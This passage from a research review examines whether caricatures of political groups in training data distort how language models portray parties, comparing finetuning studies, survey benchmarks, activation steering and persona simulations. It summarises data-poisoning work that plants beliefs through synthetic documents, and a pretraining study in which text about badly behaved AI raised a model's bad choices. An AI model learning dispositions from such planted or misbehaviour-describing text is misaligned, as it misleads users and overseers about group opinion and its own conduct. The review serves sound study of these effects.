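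Presenting the same sentences in other ways weakened the effect but didn't remove it. A therapy worksheet was the least effective presentation in all three models that Wu and colleagues tested this way, but it still produced 51 to 61% of the shift that came from the model's own replies. If a model learns from political posts in the same way, quoting an invented extremist's post in an article would reduce its influence, but much of that influence would remain.

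The effect also spread beyond the character described in training. Some models learned the thoughts of a character called Sam, and their judgments about Sam changed more than their judgments about themselves. But their judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in the training data, changed about as much as those about Sam, with differences of at most 2.4 points. Training on an invented Democrat who demands open borders might therefore change a model's view of people in general, which would be hard to detect by comparing how it portrays the two parties.

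Wu's experiments used beliefs about personal worth and ability, and a model may treat political views differently. The most effective format in these experiments, in which the model itself gives the replies, is also closer to post-training data than to a web page.

### Descriptions of AI systems in pretraining

All the experiments described so far started with models that had already finished pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, which is closer to how most web text reaches a model. The group they studied was AI systems. One model was trained on additional documents in which AI systems behave badly, which made up about 1% of its training tokens. Another was trained on a similar quantity of documents in which they behave well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and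 had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The negative documents amounted to about 5.5 billion tokens but had a much smaller effect than Kumar's. The effect didn't extend to scenarios the documents hadn't covered. It also disappeared after post-training, when the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the baseline model. Graf and colleagues likewise found that planted brand preferences mostly faded after instruction tuning.

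The effect may have been weak because the web already contains plenty of text about dangerous AI, so the model learned little from reading more. If so, new caricatures of a much-criticized party might also add little to what a model has learned from existing ones. The positive documents changed the results far more, which suggests that adding accurate descriptions of a party's members could do more good than filtering out caricatures. But the positive documents often showed an AI considering a bad action and then rejecting it, so they may simply have been better examples for this test.

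Documents that Tice and colleagues added near the end of training generally changed the models more than documents spread throughout it. Some of the late documents about badly behaved AI still raised the rate of bad choices after post-training. Synthetic-document finetuning happens even later, so Kumar's 120 documents probably had much more influence than 120 web pages scattered through pretraining would have.

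Tice and colleagues also tried teaching good behavior through fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The fiction worked much less well than documents describing how AI systems act. Plot and scenery took up many of the stories' tokens, which may explain the apparent conflict with Wu's finding that models learn from acted-out beliefs. Wu's reactions were short and expressed little besides those beliefs. A typical impostor's post is closer to those reactions than to a novel.

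There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to political parties. The researchers did only one training run for each dataset, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also measured how a model behaves when playing a member of the group, which isn't the same as what it says the group believes.

Post-training could hide a distorted portrayal without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that artificially strengthening partisan features inside a model made its text partisan before alignment training, but afterwards the text stayed informative and neutral. The paper concludes that the partisan structure remains intact, partly because a score for partisanship shifts by the same amount in both models. But that score depends only on the directions the researchers chose, so it would be identical whatever the models wrote. The evidence that the aligned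 model controls its wording is therefore stronger than the evidence that it retains the partisan structure.

### Mild partisan answers with extreme results

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a direct political test, though its training data contained no caricatures. GPT-4.1 was finetuned on 200 economics questions with measured, academic answers, in one version leaning right and in another leaning left. None of the answers mentioned parties or politicians. The models shifted in the direction of their training data on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment.

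Some of their answers were much more extreme than anything in the data. The right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences when asked what it thought about Black people. The left-leaning model was asked to make the best case for violent revolution, and wrote that nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains. A judge model scored answers for extremity from 0 to 1 on two sets of 85 questions designed to draw out hard-right and hard-left views.

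| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Graham and colleagues argue that a model infers an ideological identity from the training answers and then applies it elsewhere. If they are right, GPT-4.1 inferred an identity more extreme than those answers, producing a caricature from moderate material. The associations behind the caricature must come from earlier training, which could have included text from sincere extremists, fabricated ones or both.

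The scores don't fit this explanation perfectly. The right-leaning model became slightly more extreme on the hard-left questions than on the hard-right ones, so finetuning may also have made it more willing to give extreme answers in general. A model trained to prefer country music, with no political content, changed even more, scoring 0.65 on the hard-right questions. Placing five training examples in the original model's prompt moved its answers in the same direction as finetuning, but by less.

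*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested whether models trained to favor coastal or southern US teams would adopt the politics of those regions. Their political answers changed, but both sets of models behaved similarly, and neither moved in a clear partisan direction. Both also became less coherent. A favorite team may be too weak a clue to someone's politics, or the training may have disrupted the models without teaching them anything about a group.

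Neither experiment measured what the models believed about a party's members. A model that gives more right-wing answers might still estimate Republican opinion correctly.

### Why parties may be harder to distort

Published polls provide evidence against caricatures of a major party. Few comparable figures exist on the motives of chatbot users, so less evidence contradicted Kumar's antisocial documents. Before finetuning, Qwen rejected the claim that exploitation is users' main motive, but its answer may have reflected only a general impression.

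A model's prior knowledge protects it less against plausible errors than implausible ones. The claim that 90% of Democrats want open borders conflicts with many other things a model has learned, but a claim of 40%, when the figure in the 2019 report was 29%, is plausible enough to fit with them. Slocum's finding that plausible claims are easier to implant suggests that modest exaggerations could be more effective than extreme ones, even though each could shift an estimate only a little.

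Kumar's documents also made their claim in an unusually persuasive form. They reported that analyses had repeatedly found exploitation to be the main purpose of use, or treated this as common knowledge. When a commenter in a forum thread objected, another would explain why the finding still held. Most impostors don't cite research, so a closer political equivalent would be a network of fake news sites that publish invented polls. Articles on those sites might have a considerably larger effect than the same number of posts by fake party members.

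### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained models on caricatures of a party's members and compared their portrayals of the party with those of models trained on accurate descriptions. Kumar's method would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could choose 20 or so policy questions on which a representative survey has measured the views of both parties. A language model would then write matched sets of posts, threads and articles that differ only in how many party members they show holding each view. The table gives the example of support for open borders among Democrats, with the 2018 survey figures.

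| Set of documents | Democrats shown as wanting open borders | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Survey-faithful | 29% | Whether the model exaggerates accurate text |
| Opponents' guess | 62% | The effect of sincere misperception |
| Caricature | 100% | The effect of caricature |
| Hostile but accurate | 29% | The effect of insults alone |
| Labeled caricature | 100% | Whether marking text as satire helps |

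The dose of caricature should be set as a share of the text about the party, with survey-faithful documents making up the rest. Otherwise even a small amount of caricature could be nearly all the text on the subject in the experiment's training data, as may have happened with Kumar's 1%. If the model simply averages the documents, it should estimate support at 32.6% when caricatures make up 5% of them, 43.2% at 20%, and 64.5% at 50%. Higher estimates would mean that the model gives caricatures extra weight, and lower ones that it gives them less weight or relies on its earlier training.

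Including an invented party and a small foreign one, as well as the Democrats and Republicans, would help to separate these explanations. The documents would be the model's only source of information about the invented party. If caricatures distorted its representation of that party but not of the Democrats, the likely reason would be what it had already learned about the Democrats.

Researchers should also vary how the documents present a view. Some could state what members want, while others could be written in the voice of supposed members. Researchers should then ask each model to estimate the group's support for views the documents mentioned and views they left out, and to answer the same questions in the role of a member. Repeating these tests after ordinary post-training would show whether any distortion survives in the kind of assistant people use.

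Each of Tice's full pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, but adding documents during a short final stage of 1 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the total, also produced large effects. Using such a short stage should make it practical to repeat each condition several times, which is important because the predicted shift at the 5% dose is less than four percentage points.

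## Comparing what models say each party thinks with survey answers

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it what Republicans or Democrats think and compare its answers with those in a survey. This tests the last of the four links, whether deployed models err in the same direction as the caricatures. It can't show where an error came from, although some errors are more consistent with caricature than others.

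### Placing the parties on a scale

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. It uses ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Respondents place themselves and each party on a scale, which has four points for the abortion question and seven for the other nine. On the health insurance question, for example, 1 is government insurance and 7 is private insurance.

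The researchers asked six models to place the parties on the same scales, 20 times per question. They compared these placements, and those of the human respondents, with the average position that each party's members had chosen for themselves. Most models placed Republicans too far right and Democrats too far left, by a wider margin than the human respondents did.

They also used a questionnaire about moral values, with 30 questions on harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They had answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats, but no human guesses about how members of each party would answer.

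### Representativeness and the exaggeration factor

Jeoung and colleagues explain the errors with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People often judge a group by what is representative of it, meaning what is much more common in the group than outside it:

representativeness of an answer = share of the group giving it ÷ share of the comparison group giving it.

Red hair is representative of people of Irish descent, even though only about 10% of them have it, because less than 2% of people worldwide do. Similarly, Republicans chose point 6 on the defense spending scale 2.36 times as often as Democrats did, but their most common answer was 4, the midpoint. Someone who judges Republicans by their most distinctive answer will greatly overestimate how much defense spending they want.

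The exaggeration factor, γ, measures how far such thinking moves an estimate:

predicted average = (1 + γ) × own average − γ × other party's average.

The prediction adds γ times the real gap between the parties to the party's true average. A γ of 0 means the prediction is accurate, and a negative γ means it places the party too close to its opponents.

Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. With a γ of 0.44, the average for human guesses, the estimate for Republicans is 5.88. With GPT-4's average of 0.89, it is 6.78, close to the maximum of 7. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations across questions in parentheses.

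| Source of the estimates | γ, political questions | γ, moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 (0.86) | 0.27 (0.50) |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 (1.03) | 0.45 (0.67) |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 (0.71) | 0.60 (1.13) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 (1.74) | 0.02 (0.54) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 (1.75) | 0.90 (0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 (2.19) | −0.33 (2.18) |
| Human guesses | 0.44 (1.16) | Not available |

Llama 3 8B was the exception on moral values. It underestimated how much Republicans care about authority, loyalty and purity, and so made them look more like Democrats than they are.

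### Small gaps and large factors

The standard deviations are large partly because γ divides each error by the real gap between the parties. On women's rights, where 7 means that a woman's place is in the home, Republicans averaged 2.83 and Democrats 2.56. People guessed 3.74 for Republicans, which is less than one point too high, but the real gap is so small that γ is 3.26.

Women's rights and abortion account for all of the human average. On the other eight questions, human γ averages about −0.03, so people hardly exaggerated Republican positions. GPT-4's average on those eight questions is still 0.83, while Llama 2's falls to 0.14, much closer to the human average.

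These question-by-question factors also cover only the estimates for Republicans. The averages in scale points show that errors about Democrats can be as large or larger.

| Question, and what 7 means | Party | Members' own average | Human guess | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights: a woman's place is in the home | Republicans | 2.83 | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| | Democrats | 2.56 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
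| Health insurance: private | Republicans | 4.90 | 5.13 | 6.90 |
| | Democrats | 3.10 | 2.88 | 2.30 |
| Defense: greatly increase spending | Republicans | 4.69 | 5.12 | 6.70 |
| | Democrats | 3.68 | 3.63 | 4.10 |
| Aid to Black Americans: they should help themselves | Republicans | 5.09 | 4.52 | 6.63 |
| | Democrats | 3.80 | 3.19 | 1.75 |

On the nine questions with seven-point scales, the two parties' members were 1.1 points apart on average. The average gap was 1.5 points in people's guesses, 2.2 in Llama 2's estimates and 3.7 in GPT-3.5's. Because this comparison uses points rather than ratios, the models' exaggeration here doesn't depend on dividing by a tiny gap.

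### Whose views, and from which year?

The comparison probably overstates the errors of both models and people, because party members placed themselves on the scale, while models and people placed the party. "The Republicans" can mean the party's politicians, who may well hold more extreme or more uniform positions than its voters. However, this doesn't easily explain why models exaggerated more than people, since both answered much the same question.

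The age of the survey data could explain some of that difference. Jeoung and colleagues used the survey's cumulative file, which covers 1948 to 2020. Their figures for aid to Black Americans come from 39,725 partisans, far more than one election's survey could supply, so the averages seem to combine several decades. A respondent in 1980 judged where the parties stood at the time, but a model presumably describes today's parties, which have moved apart since then. Some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore be an accurate description of a later period. Using a single recent survey would remove this problem.

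The response format may also matter. Dias and colleagues found that people placed the parties further apart when they had to name a single position for each than when they spread tokens along a scale. The models in this test also had to give one number.

Post-training is another possible cause. Jeoung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 2 with the version before post-training. The two versions' placements matched 40% of the time. Otherwise, the earlier version often exaggerated Republican positions less, but it wasn't reliably more accurate. On aid to Black Americans, it placed both parties at 1, four points from the Republicans' own average.

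### Warning the model about stereotypes

People can sometimes correct a judgment once they know they are relying on representativeness. Jeoung and colleagues tried three ways of prompting models to do the same: explaining the heuristic before the question, asking for reasons, and asking the model to revise its first answer in light of the explanation.

They measured the results with a different number, κ. To calculate it, they found the answer that most distinguishes one party from the other in the model's replies, then divided that answer's representativeness in those replies by the share of real party members who chose it. A high κ is supposed to mean that the model treats an uncommon answer as typical.

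| Model | No warning | Explanation | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

Much of the improvement that warnings seem to bring to the four older models on the political questions may come from the calculation. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added one to each count of answers. If a model places Republicans at 6 in all of 20 runs and never places Democrats there, the ratio is 21. If it gives the same answers in all of only five runs, the ratio is 6. On five of the ten questions, asking GPT-4 for reasons lowered κ by a factor of 3.5, which is 21 divided by 6. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 gave the same answers in fewer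 runs.

Asking for a revision seems to have changed at least one answer. On the scale from liberal to conservative, the published values imply that GPT-4 changed its estimate for Republicans from 6 to 5, close to their own average of 5.11. Yet κ was higher after the revision (23.9) than with the two prompts that apparently left the answer at 6 (16.2), because fewer Republicans chose 5 than 6. κ is therefore a poor guide to whether a warning makes an estimate more accurate, and the error in scale points for each prompt would be a more direct measure.

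### Are models more accurate than people?

In some other comparisons, models estimate a group's answers better than people do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models and crowd workers to estimate how a group's answers divide among the options. The groups included Democrats and Republicans, and the questions came from Pew surveys and a new survey about interest in 235 books. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the estimate to match the group. It was 20.4% for GPT-4 and 25.0% for people. Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku also did better than people, while GPT-3.5 did slightly worse.

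These averages also cover groups defined by sex and race, so a model could be more accurate than people overall but less accurate on parties. Some tests first gave models and people the group's real answers to five similar questions, which reduced the errors of both. Meister and colleagues did not find the models' advantage impressive, because people are known to judge the opposing party poorly.

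Whether a model is more accurate than people can also depend on which people are guessing. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 partisans six questions about environmentally friendly consumption, then told GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of each party. On a five-point scale, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and the Republican version of the model averaged 3.08. Real Democrats averaged 4.15 and the Democratic version averaged 4.58. The gap between the parties was 0.42 points among real partisans and 1.49 in the model's answers. By the formula above, γ is about 1.5 for Republicans and 1.0 for Democrats, as high as for some of the models Jeoung and colleagues tested.

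Even an exaggerated portrayal can correct users whose own picture is less accurate, as the model's version of Republicans could for Democrats. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the model. Republicans judged Democrats more accurately than the model did, with an error of 0.24 against the model's 0.56. After a ten-minute conversation with the model playing a political opponent, both groups' estimates became more accurate, though Democrats improved more.

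In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) used more recent survey data. They asked GPT-4o-mini how various groups had answered 84 policy questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 Americans. Asking the model for the whole distribution of answers gave better estimates than role-play in 77% of comparisons. The estimates tended to make groups slightly more varied than they were, rather than flattening them.

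GPT-4o-mini estimated the average views of moderates best and those of conservatives worst. The typical error in a group's average was 0.147 on the study's scale. After the researchers adjusted for the question and other traits, the error was 0.065 larger for very conservative people than for moderates, but only 0.013 larger for very liberal people. The groups were defined by ideology, not party. The measure ignores the direction of errors, so some may have made conservatives look too moderate. The survey results came out before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may include summaries of them.

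Some errors do not come from exaggerating differences between parties. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared nine model configurations with polls from the 2024 presidential campaign. All nine overestimated how many Americans viewed Kamala Harris favorably. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and web search did not consistently help. Errors about Donald Trump were smaller and varied with the poll used for comparison. No value of γ can produce the overestimate for Harris, because the question was about the whole electorate.

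None of these direct estimates comes from a model released in 2026. Researchers have mostly tested newer models through role-play, and the models' errors vary. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were all less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats on vaccine safety. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.1 exaggerated partisans' hostility to the other side, while Gemini exaggerated their loyalty to their own. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) found that some models separated the two parties' social circles too sharply, but others mainly gave people too few Republican contacts.

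A model's own stance is distinct from its estimates of a party's views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the positions of 43 models with those of voters and legislators, and found that a single model could be very liberal on one topic and very conservative on another.

### Exaggeration without fabricated text

Accurate text can lead a model to exaggerate the differences between parties. Journalists write about party members' views mostly where the parties disagree. A sentence such as "Republicans are more likely than Democrats to want higher defense spending" is true, but doesn't specify how many Republicans want it. A model trained on many such sentences could learn which party is further right on each issue and still overestimate the gap between them.

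Models also seem to rely heavily on party even when they have other information. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, 2026) gave 18 models profiles of real survey respondents and found that partisanship dominated the models' predictions on every issue. In the finetuning experiment by Graham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave extreme answers after training on measured ones, which is further evidence that models can go beyond their training text.

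Jeoung and colleagues' evidence that representativeness causes these errors is mixed. Errors were larger on defense spending, where Republicans' most distinctive answer differs from their most common one, than on the liberal-conservative scale, where the two are the same. The largest error about Republicans was 2.01 points on defense spending and 0.89 on the liberal-conservative scale. But this compares only two questions. A separate measure of how strongly distinctive answers pull on the estimates was negative for Llama 2's placements of Republicans and close to zero for GPT-4's.

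The size of the exaggeration is also hard to explain by caricature alone. In the example with averages of 5 and 3, suppose sincere text places Republicans at 5 and every caricature places them at 7. A model that learned the plain average would reach GPT-4's 6.78 only if caricatures made up 89% of the passages. The studies of online content don't suggest a share close to that. Training might give caricatures more weight than plain averaging does, but then much of the exaggeration would come from how models learn.

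### Errors that would point to caricature

The formula for γ suggests a better test. If both parties average 4 on some question, the predicted average is 4 for any value of γ, so a model that places one party at 6 can't be exaggerating a real difference. Neither can a model that gets the direction of a difference wrong. Jeoung and colleagues acknowledge that some stereotypes have no basis in fact and come from misinformation or propaganda. Their formula doesn't cover these stereotypes.

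Sincere misperception could still explain such an error. Parker reports in *The Atlantic* that partisans judge their opponents fairly well on standard policy issues such as taxes and health care, but tend to believe a caricature of them on culture-war issues. The ANES figures fit this quite well. Human γ for Republicans was 0.13 on health insurance and 0.11 on government services, but 3.26 on women's rights and 1.4 on abortion. A false portrayal of Republicans on women's rights could therefore have come from ordinary opponents who sincerely believed it.

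Health insurance is more informative, because people judged Republicans' views on it well and the models didn't. GPT-4's γ was 0.61 and GPT-3.5's was 1.11. But these errors aren't good evidence of synthetic caricature. The parties do differ on health insurance, they may have moved further apart since many of the respondents answered, and no investigation described earlier found fabricated posts about Republicans' views on it.

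Models can also learn misperceptions as facts about public opinion. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that four models accurately predicted how willing people in different countries think others are to contribute money. A model that knows such perceptions might confuse what a group believes with what others think it believes. Asking the model for both figures would show whether it can tell them apart.

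The pattern of errors so far gives little support to the idea that caricatures cause them. Most of the clear cases of impostors found online imitated feminists or Black activists, whereas Gong and colleagues found the largest errors for conservatives. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning text in open corpora, which could explain the larger errors for conservatives.

The strongest evidence would be a model reproducing a specific invented claim. If a model estimated that a third of feminists want to abolish Father's Day, and a survey found that almost none do, the error would more likely come from the 4chan hoax, or sincere posts that repeated it, than from exaggeration of a real difference. Standard surveys rarely ask about demands that hardly anyone makes, so none of the comparisons above could detect this kind of error.

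### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Researchers can also look for representations of political groups in a model's activations, without relying on its answers. Tam fitted the probe for congressional tweets at each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers to find where the model separates the parties. In the first layers, the probe did little better than guessing. By layer 18, it ranked 94.5% of pairs correctly using a single direction in the activations.

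Tam then changed the activations along this direction while the model completed 150 political prompts. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive coverage. When pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a Republican congressman. The direction therefore affects what the model writes, in addition to helping a probe classify tweets.

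The results were less consistent on other prompts. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right, but cited a Democratic senator in one case and medical associations in the other. When asked about adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats, the left-leaning version had Barack Obama call it a "grave threat", while the right-leaning version called it "a power grab by Trump". With the direction removed, the model gave a conservative answer on Medicare for All and a neutral one about Bernie Sanders.

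This pattern suggests that the direction captures how each party's politicians talk and whom they quote more reliably than what the parties want. The tweets provide even less evidence about voters, since they all came from members of Congress. To test whether the direction also affects how the model represents voters, researchers could steer the model along it and ask how many Republicans want private health insurance. If the estimate didn't change, the model would be representing Republican voters somewhere else.

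## Tests in which models play members of a party

Researchers can also have a model answer a survey question as a party member instead of asking it what members think. One persona prompt used for this begins "You are a Republican. You are a 45 year old White Male" and goes on to list education, income, state and other details. The researchers repeat the question for hundreds of invented people and count the answers as they would in a poll.

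### Why researchers simulate respondents

Real surveys take time and money. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that privacy rules also limit what researchers can collect, and census data leave out most beliefs and preferences. Simulated respondents, sometimes called "silicon samples", avoid these problems. Researchers have proposed them for opinion surveys, product testing and labeling data, and some companies already sell them. Role-play also produces material that a direct estimate can't, such as forum posts, interviews and conversations.

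### Caricature measured against the model's own defaults

Cheng and colleagues made an early attempt to measure caricature in role-play. They had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, three of them political, collected 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic, and applied two tests to them.

The first test, individuation, checks whether a persona's texts are distinctive. A classifier learns to tell them apart from texts on the same topic by an unspecified "person". The score is the classifier's accuracy on texts it hasn't seen. In the interviews, the average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, so scores differed little between personas.

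The second test, exaggeration, checks whether the persona crowds out the topic. Take a conservative's comments about health. The researchers compared what a "person" writes about health with what a conservative writes when given no topic, and picked out the words that distinguish the two sets. They converted the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and drew an axis from the health words to the conservative words. The score is

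exaggeration = (a − b) ÷ (c − b),

where a is how closely the conservative's health comments align with this axis, b is the figure for an ordinary person's health comments, and c is the figure for a conservative with no topic. A conservative who scores 0 discusses health like anyone else. One who scores 1 sounds the same as when asked to talk about nothing in particular.

The conservative persona had one of the five highest average scores in both the forum and the interviews. The non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were also in the top five in both settings, joined by the Black persona in the forum and the 80-year-old persona in the interviews. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health and finance produced more exaggeration than specific ones, and the difference between uncontroversial and controversial topics was largest for the conservative and liberal personas. A simulated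 conservative therefore seems more likely to bring up conservatism when the topic has little to do with it.

Cheng and colleagues did not compare the simulated text with text by real conservatives. A high score means that GPT-4's responses as a conservative resemble how the model generally portrays conservatives. It doesn't show that the views expressed are more extreme than those of real conservatives. The test can also miss stereotypes. When GPT-4 played a woman and was given no topic, it praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet this persona scored low.

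### Imitating members as outsiders do

Wang and colleagues compared models with members of a group and with outsiders imitating them. For each question and identity, they collected 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders and 100 from each of the four models. They measured the similarity between answers in six ways, based on wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale.

Two of the questions for each identity asked for political opinions, on subjects such as immigration and health care. With four models and six measures, these two questions gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. But on a question about what it is like to be White in America, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 23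 of 24 comparisons. So a model can give an outsider's account of a group's identity without doing the same for its political opinions.

When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, for example, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. A person imagining blindness might well think of this, but someone who has been blind for decades would have little reason to bring it up. The political equivalent is a simulated Republican who relates every subject to being a Republican, and Cheng's exaggeration score measures roughly this tendency.

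As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced identity labels with names, such as Darnell Pierre for a Black man, because web text includes its author's name more often than their race. This usually brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real Black people, though not with every model, and it helped less for White personas. Using names would do little to improve party personas, since few names reveal how someone votes.

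### Party members who all agree

In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues found flattening in nearly every group and model. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five positions on the scale. They tried to increase the variety by raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

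Newer models also exaggerate the differences between parties and understate the variation within them. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol the demographic profiles of real survey respondents. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one, and the standard deviation within each party was 41% to 91% of the real figure.

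These two errors reinforce each other. Suppose the parties' real averages are one point apart and opinion within each party has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If opinion follows a bell curve, about a quarter of Republicans are to the left of the average Democrat. GPT-6.1-Sol's errors would change the gap to 2.2 points and the standard deviation to 0.6, leaving only about one Republican in 7,000 to the left of the average Democrat.

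GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models, but it answered all the questions for each persona at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The researchers also tested it on only one of their three surveys. Qwen and Gemma exaggerated the party gap least on the most recent survey, from 2024. Part of the exaggeration on the older surveys could therefore reflect real changes in the parties, although the questions also differed. Even on the 2024 survey, the two models' simulated gaps were 1.4 and 1.6 times the real ones.

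Bang and colleagues also explain why a higher temperature is a poor remedy. Real members of a party differ from one another in lasting ways, and mostly give the same answer when asked again. Raising the temperature makes each simulated member's answers less consistent without creating lasting differences between members. With Qwen, the usual ways of adding variety, including higher temperatures and invented life stories, produced personas whose answers were only 33% to 59% as stable as those of people questioned twice, ten days apart.

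The paper's own method gives each persona lasting differences, such as a level of interest in politics and specific issues on which it departs from its party. It then adjusts the answers to match published survey results for each party. The method reproduces the connections between people's opinions better than the alternatives at the same level of consistency. But the adjustment is guaranteed to remove the exaggerated gap between the parties, so the gap's removal doesn't show that the model represents the parties more accurately.

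### Personas with a life story

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether more detailed life stories make simulated partisans misjudge their opponents the way real partisans do. They had pretrained models without post-training write about 40,000 life stories as transcripts of open-ended interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens each. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text. The researchers matched the stories to real respondents by party and other traits, and compared them with short prompts that only listed those traits.

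The tests used questions from three surveys. The first asks partisans to rate both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence, and the hostility gap is how much better members rate their own party than opponents rate it. The second measures the gap between how willing people think the other party is to undermine democracy and how willing its own members think it is. The third measures how much people exaggerate what the other side thinks of the two parties. The table gives the range across five models that had not been post-trained. For the third survey, it lists only the Republican figures because the published human baseline for Democrats is incomplete.

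| Measure | Party | Real people | Short prompts | Life stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility gap | Democrats | 1.63 | 0.05 to 0.69 | 0.70 to 1.26 |
| | Republicans | 1.61 | 0.09 to 0.63 | 0.94 to 1.32 |
| Suspected threat to democracy | Democrats | 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.36 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| | Republicans | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| Exaggerated view of what opponents think | Republicans | 1.18 | −1.51 to 4.50 | 1.01 to 2.72 |

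Life stories helped most on the third measure, where they brought four of the five models within 0.2 of the human figure. Short prompts sometimes got even the direction wrong. Life stories helped less consistently on the second measure: for Republicans, at least one kind of short prompt reproduced the overall distribution of answers better than life stories did in two of the five models.

With short prompts, simulated partisans were less hostile and less suspicious than real ones, so the errors on the first two measures are the opposite of caricature. Partisans tend to overestimate their opponents' hostility, so a model that simply copied outsiders' accounts of a party should have made its members too hostile. Perhaps models without post-training follow short prompts only loosely and answer partly at random, which would move both parties' answers towards the middle of the scale.

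Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, a post-trained model, with a more elaborate method in which it first reasoned about each persona. Its average hostility gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 were roughly right, and closer to the human figures than most. But the published effect sizes imply that its answers within each party varied only about half as much as people's.

More detail can also make a simulation worse. Li and colleagues sampled people's age, sex, race and state from census data, then had models invent the rest of each persona. The more the models invented, the further left the simulated public moved. With the most detailed personas, written and played by Llama 3.1 70B, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kang's results. Kang matched life stories to people whose party was known, while Li's models could choose each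 persona's politics, so they could create too many Democrats and still portray members of both parties accurately.

### Opinions after a balanced briefing

These tests all compare opinions at a single moment, but *Before You Poll with LLMs* compares how the opinions of people and personas change after they read balanced arguments. The human data come from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters read briefings and discussed policy. The researchers gave five models personas based on these voters and had the models answer the same questions with and without the briefings.

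Five questions concerned hostility to political opponents. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements such as "They just don't know enough." A negative change is supposed to mean that hostility fell.

| Respondents | Number of people or personas | Published change in hostility |
|---|---|---|
| People | 526 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
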